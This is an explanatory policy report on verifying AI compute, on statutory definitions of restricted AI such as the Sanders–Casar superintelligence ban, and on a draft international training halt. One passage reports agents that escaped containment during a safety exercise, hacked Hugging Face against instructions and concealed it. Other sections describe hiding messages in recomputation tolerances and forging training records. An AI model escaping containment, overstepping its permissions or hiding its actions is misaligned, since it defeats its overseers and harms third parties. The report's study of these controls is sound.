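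The gateway would compute hashes of the data passing through it. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone with the data can recompute, but that does not reveal the data. Inspectors would keep the hashes while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would send the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the declared model to see whether it gives the same output. As in the search for missing chips, the chance of catching at least one false record in n checks is 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)ⁿ.

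If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, however many records there are. This assumes that inspectors always recognise a false record when they check it. If they recognise only half, they need about twice as many checks.

False records can be difficult to recognise because rounding differences often make the same model give slightly different results when it runs again. If inspectors tolerate small differences, an operator can use them to encode hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip generates text at full speed and the operator controls all of it.

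Better recomputation tools would close much of this gap. *DiFR* (2025) introduced a method that compares a model's output with a trusted rerun using the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The method could reliably detect within 300 tokens (short pieces of text) that a provider had substituted a cheaper, less precise version of the model. *Vosti* (2026) presents a system that makes results identical to the last bit by fixing the sequence of calculations for a given model and set-up. Cankaya and colleagues have yet to test the gateway design in hardware.

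### Shavit's scheme for checking training

Recomputation can also check training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the most complete early scheme, named after a 2022 language model. It has six steps:

1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each specialised AI chip, starting at the factory.
2. At random moments, firmware (the chip's built-in software) copies the part of the model's weights that is in the chip's memory. The operator stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it. If the operator knew the timing, it could swap in innocent weights just beforehand.
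3. The operator keeps a record of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints of the whole model. It gives the inspectors hashes of this record.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random and check their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the stored hashes.
5. On a computer cluster that both sides trust, the inspectors pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and rerun the training between them. The result should be very close to the second checkpoint.
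6. Once the inspectors accept the record as genuine, they use it to check the rules, such as a limit on total FLOP or a ban on certain training data.

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden training run. They don't have to repeat the whole run, which would take as much computation as the original.

#### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses some of them for 30 days to exceed a legal limit by 10²⁵ FLOP. At the chips' full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, this takes about 3,860 chips, or 3.86% of the total. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so the chance that a chip saves at least one in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.86% × 95% = 3.67% chance of holding evidence. For a 90% chance of finding some, the inspectors need to sample

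log(1 − 0.90) ÷ log(1 − 0.0367) ≈ 62 chips

every 30 days, or about 750 a year. Only snapshots taken after the run passes the limit count as evidence, so Shavit's guarantee covers runs that reach at least twice the limit. Small runs are much harder to catch. For a run the size of GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to sample 24,300 of the company's chips a year.

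Shavit also estimated the staff needed to catch a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to sample roughly 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The world's stock may reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, compared with 30 million in Shavit's example. That would raise the number of inspectors to nearly 390, still a small organisation by the standards of international inspection.

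#### Forged records

The weakest part of the scheme is the recomputation in step 5. Shavit adapted it from "proof of learning", a method for showing who trained a model, and other researchers had already found ways to fool that method with forged records. A government might also be willing to use more compute on a convincing forgery than it used on the forbidden run.

Shavit suggests two defences. Operators could submit hashes of their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot know which weights the chips will save. They could also be required to start every run from random weights that inspectors can reproduce, which would stop them from passing off one long run as several short ones. Neither defence is provably secure, and Shavit leaves finding a method that is to future research.

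Shavit also had no straightforward way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and so proposed exempting some chips from logging. The 2026 power tests suggest that an outside probe could show when an exempt chip starts training.

### Functions built into the chip

Shavit's snapshots depend on the chip running approved firmware, so the chip's security matters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on an August 2024 workshop and examines verification functions that designers could build into chips. One is workload attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what it has run.

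Baker and colleagues base their on-chip layer on two existing features. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip starts only with approved system software, which could then keep the records. Confidential Computing lets two parties combine secret data in a program both have approved, without either seeing the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

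A chip could also refuse to run work that breaks the rules. This would combine checking with enforcement, like the licensing bill that Foster plans for 2027. Whoever controlled the approvals could shut down a rival's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone blocks a chip.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a broader system called flexHEG in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. Its main components are a "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the device would intercept data exchanged between chips and compare it with the declared work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers new chip designs, retrofits, and changes to firmware and software. FlexHEGs were still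 at an early design stage in April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Chip security has a poor record. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for establishing trust in hardware. Manufacturers can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but hardware flaws usually last for the life of the chip. In a US–China agreement, each side would also have to trust chips that the other side's companies might have designed or made. Baker and colleagues say that separate monitoring devices avoid the worst of these problems, because engineers can design them for security instead of speed and add them to existing AI chips. But on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, and they expect the layers of verification to work best in combination.

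### When training looks like inference

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference. It can take most of the compute, and a developer can do it on separate chips that never perform the backward step. A probe on one of those chips would record much the same pattern as a probe on a chip serving customers.

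Rahman and Tajdari came closest to testing this when they mixed training with up to 20 times as much inference on the same chips. After retraining, their classifier still detected at least 87% of these disguised workloads, including ones it had not seen. But every chip in that test did some training, which gave the classifier a signal to detect. If a developer runs the two jobs on separate chips, inspectors would have to identify the smaller group of chips that update the weights, or use other evidence.

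Inspectors could take Shavit's snapshots from inference chips too, which could help them detect reinforcement learning. The weights would change repeatedly during a reinforcement learning run but stay the same on chips that serve a finished model. Gateway records could also help, because the model's training attempts stay inside the data center. If the chips generated far more text than the gateway recorded leaving, the operator would have to explain the difference. The 2026 prototypes did not test either approach. One of Shavit's defences against forgery is also harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because the operator cannot submit hashes of training data that the model has not yet generated.

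Even a perfect test for training might not be enough. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that current compute thresholds count only training, although developers can get more capability from a finished model by letting it reason longer or try repeatedly, sometimes using about as much compute as a small training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation.

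The alternative is to inspect the content of the work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers automatically screening all prompts, tool use and outputs for banned research, and reviewing training data. This would be far more intrusive than a power meter because it would cover private conversations and company secrets. It would also miss work in secret data centers.

### Protecting secrets

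Countries may refuse to restrict their own companies unless they can see that rivals face similar limits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that countries may also reject inspections that expose important secrets. An AI company's secrets include its model weights, training data and methods. Inspectors also need to keep some of their tests secret, because an operator that knew every test in advance could prepare for them.

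The trusted cluster in Shavit's scheme is one way to give inspectors results they can trust while keeping the operator's data private. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply and guard the computers, so they can trust the results. The operator controls the outside connections of the room that holds the computers and supervises the people working there, so it knows that its data has not left. Only a short result leaves the room, such as whether a model passed a test. In Cankaya and colleagues' gateway, a passive splitter in the optical cable gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that they are getting only hashes.

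Power readings could also reveal confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals from chips to recover models' structure and weights, and even users' text. Their own probe took 10 million readings a second, but their classifier worked almost as well with one reading in 256. Inspectors could therefore agree to use a slower probe, which would probably expose less. Rahman and Tajdari's readings, taken once a second, contain no text, weights or training data.

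### Chips already sold, and the cost

Many chips already in use lack the security features that on-chip checks need. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025 would cost $210 billion.

Today's chips will become a smaller share of the world's stock as it grows. If the stock kept growing 2.5 times a year and every new chip had the right features, today's chips would make up 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two. That smaller share would help with a rule that applies only to the largest training runs, but much less with a fixed limit such as 10²⁵ FLOP, because the old chips would still provide unmonitored capacity equivalent to tens of millions of H100s.

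External devices don't require replacing chips, but the most precise version would need a sensor or network tap for every chip, or millions in total. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Rahman and Tajdari's method uses readings that chips already produce and does not measurably slow them down. A more detailed monitoring tool they cite increases running time by 1,200% to 5,300%.

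Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the staff. Shavit's scheme would also require operators to store model checkpoints, which may take up terabytes each, and to pay for the recomputation. Shavit gives no total, but notes that companies would accept an extra 1% on the cost of training much more readily than 20%. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could start with methods closer to ready and replace insecure chips over a longer period.

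## How does a statute define the AI it restricts?

A law that restricts AI can identify the systems it covers by the compute used to train them, their capabilities, their developer's size or spending, or a named activity such as releasing a model. The laws in force in the EU and California start with compute, because a developer can calculate it before training begins. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September 2026, uses compute to define which systems it would temporarily pause, but capabilities to define which it would permanently ban. Critics say that existing models have some of the capabilities it would outlaw.

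### Four kinds of trigger

A compute threshold is the easiest trigger to apply. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would need about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several American laws and bills. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the run's compute would cost about $140 million. A company planning such a run knows in advance that the law will cover it, and few companies can afford one.

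Compute thresholds catch large general-purpose models whatever their use, but miss small, specialised models that are dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom made this objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A developer can also train a small model cheaply on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. To address this, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

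A compute threshold must also specify which operations count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on text and another 3 × 10²⁵ to refine it with reinforcement learning. California's law counts both stages, so the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds its limit. If the law counted only the first stage, the model would fall below the limit.

Capability triggers target the danger more directly. A ban on models that can help design a biological weapon would apply to a small specialised model as well as a huge general one, and would not go out of date as training methods improved. But it is hard to prove what a model can do. Developers find out by testing it after training, and a model that fails a test may later pass with a better prompt or extra tools. A court would need to know which test counts and what score is too high. This matters especially in criminal law, because the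 US Supreme Court held in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) that criminal statutes must be definite enough for ordinary people to understand what they prohibit.

Lawmakers use revenue and spending thresholds to spare universities and small firms, and accountants can check both figures. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product would avoid those duties, however large its models. A spending threshold would cover it, but as computing gets cheaper, a model that costs $100 million to train today may cost half as much in a few years and fall below a fixed $100 million threshold.

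A statute that restricts named activities is also fairly easy to apply, because courts are used to deciding whether someone sold or published something. But a developer could create the same danger through an activity the statute doesn't name. Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938, a 2025 bill reproduced on Congress.wiki, regulates deployment, which it defines as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, including through an open-source release. A company that used a model only internally, for example to design the model's successor, would not be deploying it under that definition.

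### Laws in the EU, California and New York

Of the four measures below, only the EU AI Act lets a regulator take a model off the market, while the others mainly require disclosure.

| Law | Models covered | Developers with the full duties | Can it stop a model? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP | Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market | Yes | Duties began in August 2025, and European Commission enforcement in August 2026 |
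| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Those with revenue above $500 million | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Those with revenue above $500 million | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Any company developing such a model | No | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |

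The EU uses 10²⁵ FLOP as a first filter. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and can then argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. Providers of designated models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. If a provider does not comply, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

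SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting critical safety incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer could comply with the law by publishing a plan that accepts a high risk and then following it. In September 2026, Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

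The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended law creates a state office to oversee developers and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

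The thresholds cover very different sets of models, as four examples show:

| Model | EU presumption | California frontier model | Full California duties | Sanders–Casar pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A 1.1 × 10²⁶ model from a firm with $200 million in revenue | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same model from a firm with $2 billion in revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

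DeepSeek-R1 falls below every threshold in the table, and only the EU could still bring it under the strictest rules, by designating it. California's limit is ten times the EU's, and GPT-4 falls between the two.

#### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a federal law, a power called preemption. Republicans tried to add a preemption provision to the annual defence bill in November 2025, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, but the final bill left it out. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's law stays in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

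The *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), a House bill, would place a temporary moratorium on certain state restrictions on AI models. Congress Docket lists no action on it since committees received it in December 2025. The full title of Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft federal framework includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". The draft would also place a duty of care on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*.

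The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 House discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has a part on governing frontier AI. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office, the draft defines "frontier model", "large frontier developer", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", all terms that California's SB 53 already uses. It would also give a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department.

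### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, would permanently ban superintelligence and its "precursors" and temporarily pause advanced AI. The ban and the pause have different triggers, so a model could be illegal under one but not the other.

#### The definition of superintelligence

According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

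The sponsors narrowed the first part of the definition before introducing the bill. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied it to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, and to systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors then changed "match or exceed" to "beats", which excludes AI that is only as capable as a person.

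The bill defines "superintelligence" more broadly than usual. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the term generally means AI that surpasses even artificial general intelligence, which would equal human reasoning. Under the bill, a system could be worse than people at nearly half of all tasks and still qualify as superintelligent.

#### The precursor traits

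The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, according to the libertarian magazine Reason in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). They include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
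- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and the ban covers internal deployment. This closes the gap in Hawley's definition, but the ban also reaches far beyond AI companies. "Possess" could apply to anyone who downloads the weights of an open model with one of the traits, and "fund" could apply to an investor.

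#### The pause and the new department

The pause would cover advanced AI systems, which the bill's section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, similar to a licence, to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

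The department would monitor frontier models throughout their development and use, with support from an advisory board of experts. Sanders and Casar also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The precursor ban is separate from the pause, so a charter alone would not make it legal to build a system that can deceive people or speed up AI research.

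#### Penalties and international agreements

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business.

Reason points out that criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, people are generally reckless if they know of a substantial risk and ignore it. An engineer who trained a model despite evidence that it might learn to deceive people could therefore be prosecuted even if they didn't want that result.

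The bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. The aim of chip controls would then be to stop anyone from building superintelligence, rather than to keep an American lead. The domestic ban would apply even if other countries had not agreed to one.

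#### Testing the bill on current models

The precursor clause is the one most likely to cover current models, and the evidence below comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems.

| Clause | Evidence | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ or more operations | 100,000 H100s can do this in about three days | Yes, for almost any frontier model |
| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | AI use in research accounted for most of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress | Probably |
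| Can get around restrictions to hack | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Yes |
| Can deceive humans | The same agents tried to hide what they were doing | Yes |
| Beats humans in most domains or tasks | Depends on the tasks and the people in the comparison | Unclear |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity | No safe test can show it directly | Unclear, but probably not |

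In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Lawyers could argue over whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the clause also covers automating research, which the word "greatly" does not limit.

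The hacking evidence is stronger because it comes from something models actually did. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and attacked Hugging Face to find answers to a task they had been given. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, and tried to hide it.

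The main definition is much harder to apply. Suppose a court tested a model on 1,000 cognitive tasks, and the model beat an average adult on 800 of them but the best human expert on only 300. The model would count as superintelligent if the statute compared it with an average adult, but it would be legal if the comparison were with the best expert. The choice of tasks matters as much. A test of exam questions and programming problems would favour the model, while one that included running a business for a year might not. A workable statute would need to name the comparison group and the tasks, or let an agency choose them.

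#### Would it criminalise existing AI?

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier companies develop today, and this is largely right about the precursor clause. The sponsors' press release says that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill lists both traits. Reason also objects that the bill would punish systems for what they could do instead of harm they have done, and that it mentions recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly building better AI) without defining it.

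The sponsors cite these abilities as a reason to pass the bill, so they seem to have meant it to apply to current models. Casar has answered a broader form of the objection by saying that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes AI will lead to medical breakthroughs. He tells critics who prefer voluntary commitments that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Some AI company employees also support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

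Companies might be able to keep existing models by removing the banned traits under the department's supervision. The ability to do AI research would be hard to remove because it uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming. A model good enough to write a company's software can also write the code for training experiments. Removing that ability could therefore mean giving up programming, one of the main commercial uses of AI.

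People who share the sponsors' concerns disagree about the permanent ban. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and says a pause of several years may be necessary. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), written before the sponsors released the full text, he opposes the bill because the ban would be permanent and unilateral. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

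Congress could pursue the same aim with different wording. It could limit the crime to training new systems, give owners of existing ones time to comply, and punish only people who knew that a model had a banned trait. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. That bill would need to define the term, which the present bill does not, because AI developers already use AI to write code. It could ban an activity, such as letting AI systems run training experiments on their successors without human approval. Investigators could check a company's records for this without having to decide how intelligent the system was.

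### Other bills to license or halt frontier AI

Hawley's S. 2938 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and would make developers take part in a testing programme, to be created in the Energy Department within 90 days. According to Congress Docket, testers would run classified evaluations, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, and give each developer a formal risk report. The fine for violations is at least $1 million a day. At that minimum, a year of violations would take almost three-quarters of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year.

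The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options that could include nationalising some AI systems. S. 2938 starts with a narrower set of models than the Sanders–Casar bill and postpones deciding how much to restrict them. That makes it easier to apply, but a company might use a model internally before the testing requirement had any effect.

The U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, a bill from the previous Congress, would have put a review office in the Commerce Department. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In June 2026, a House member introduced a bill to create a new department, which the American Institute of Physics lists as the *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). An office inside an existing department can start work sooner because it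 can use that department's staff and legal authority. A new cabinet department would have more independence, but Congress would have to fund it and the Senate would have to confirm its head before it could write many rules.

In March, Sanders also introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. According to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the ban covers upgrades to large AI data centers as well as new ones. The required laws would have to provide for federal safety reviews, protections for workers and the environment, and community approval. The Energy Department could inspect sites and would publish quarterly reports on each one, giving regulators much of the data that outside analysts now have to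 estimate. The Commerce Department would restrict exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

Construction is an easy trigger to enforce because building sites are easy to see. But the moratorium would leave existing data centers running, and their owners could use them to train more advanced models. It would limit growth in total compute without limiting any particular model.

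### Keeping a threshold up to date

A fixed number of operations becomes a worse measure of capability as AI methods improve. Lawmakers can deal with this by letting an agency change the number, requiring regular reviews, or setting an expiry date.

The EU delegates the most power. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold or add other measures through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. This power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

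California is more cautious and lets only the legislature change the law's definitions. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must review them every year and recommend changes. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* would give a state agency a similar advisory role, but the bill stalled in May 2026, when the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills.

S. 2938 falls between the European and Californian approaches. The Energy Department could propose a new definition of advanced AI, but Congress would have to approve it. This keeps the decision with elected lawmakers but slows changes. If the department proposed a lower threshold after a dangerous model appeared, the old one would remain in force until both chambers approved the new one.

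American drafters also have to state clearly what an agency may change. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes, but it recognised that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term. If a statute restricted "advanced AI" without defining the term or authorising an agency to do so, judges would therefore have the final say on what it means. The statute would be easier to defend in court if it set a starting threshold of 10²⁵ operations and specified when and how the agency could revise it.

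A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. This forces them to reconsider an outdated threshold, but companies may wait for the restriction to end. Sanders's two moratoriums would instead end when certain conditions were met. The data center ban would last until Congress passed the required laws, and the pause on advanced AI would last until the new department was ready. A president or Congress opposed to AI could prolong the pause by understaffing the department, and one that favoured AI could end it early by staffing it quickly and approving weak rules. A statute could make both tactics harder by specifying the minimum tests and rules that must be in place before development resumes.

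## What would an international halt built on chip controls require?

An international halt would require the United States and China to stop their largest training runs, admit each other's inspectors to their data centers and keep other countries from overtaking them. They would also have to locate nearly all of the world's AI chips. No national law can achieve a halt alone, because it binds developers in only one country.

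The most detailed plan is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. On their timetable, inspectors would bring the largest clusters under control within days. Small hidden sites and research that needs few chips would be much harder to control.

### Limits on training

The draft sorts training runs by total FLOP. Its numbers are best guesses that negotiators could change.

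| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The draft's upper limit on training compute is a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 used and a twentieth of what GPT-4 used. Scher and colleagues set it that low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods keep increasing what the same compute can achieve. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so the draft limits how much further they may be trained rather than trying to recall them.

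For a run in the monitored band, the developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. The agreement's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt work it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the upper limit.

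The draft treaty would let companies keep running their existing models. That made sense in August 2025, when none of those models clearly seemed able to speed up AI research much. But Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can substantially automate AI development, a treaty has to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive checks. METR estimates that AI use caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that developers are at or near that point. A treaty signed now would need rules on how people may use existing models, but the draft concentrates on training.

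### A council of two

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only if all its members agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and classify research, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, its director-general could lower a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could admit new members, but the draft does not guarantee a vote to any other country.

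Taiwan makes most AI chips, but China claims the island as its territory and would be unlikely to let it sign a halt agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

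A council of two can act quickly, but each member has a veto. A "challenge inspection", a short-notice search of a suspected secret site, needs the whole council's consent, so the United States or China could block a search on its own territory. This weakens the agreement where it matters most, because these two countries are the best able to run a large secret project. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other side still would not know what was in the building.

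A sister draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoids this problem. It has the same compute limits but creates an international agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, and a conference of all the treaty's members would elect the other ten. Each council member would have one vote, and a simple majority could order an inspection. A medium-sized training run would be approved unless the agency objected or asked for more time within 30 days. This design removes the veto and gives other countries a real say. But it would probably be harder to get the United States and China to sign, because smaller countries could outvote them on searches of their most sensitive sites.

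### Finding the chips

Under the MIRI draft, any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work together on a task, or if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals but many universities and small companies, and more of them as chips improve. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B200s equals about 18 H100s, which is already over the threshold. The November 2026 US rule on rented compute starts at about 758 H100s, about 47 times the draft's threshold.

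Owners would keep their chips. A large data center could stay where it is, with inspectors and monitoring equipment on site. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a shared facility and use it over the network, as cloud customers do.

#### How long a forbidden run takes

The size of a cluster determines how quickly it could break the rules. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is its 8-bit speed at 50% utilisation. For 10,000 chips, the upper limit is

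10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁵ seconds, or about 1.2 days

away. For 16 chips it is

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

away. The plan's deadlines for registering clusters follow from these times:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
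| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | None |

At the slower 16-bit speed assumed earlier, each run would take two and a half times as long, so these figures are cautious. The draft's main text is stricter than the timetable in its appendix, giving countries 120 days to register and consolidate every covered cluster, including the smallest.

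The early deadlines would cover most of the world's AI chips, because a small number of large sites hold most of them, but smaller owners would still have time to cheat. An owner with just under 10,000 chips would have until day 10, long enough to perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than eight times the limit. An owner with just under 1,000 chips could do the same by day 100. Because reporting is compulsory from day 1, only an owner who hid a cluster could exploit the gap, and the resulting model would be trained with less than half the compute used for GPT-4. This risk is modest compared with leaving the largest sites unmonitored while inspectors look for the small ones.

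#### Which methods work at each size

Scher and colleagues rate eleven ways of finding chips, separately for a country's own authorities and for foreign inspectors. The table lists those they rate very useful:

| H100-equivalents | For domestic authorities | For foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and above | Compulsory reports, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews | Compulsory reports, sales records, inspections, satellites, power monitoring, whistleblowers |
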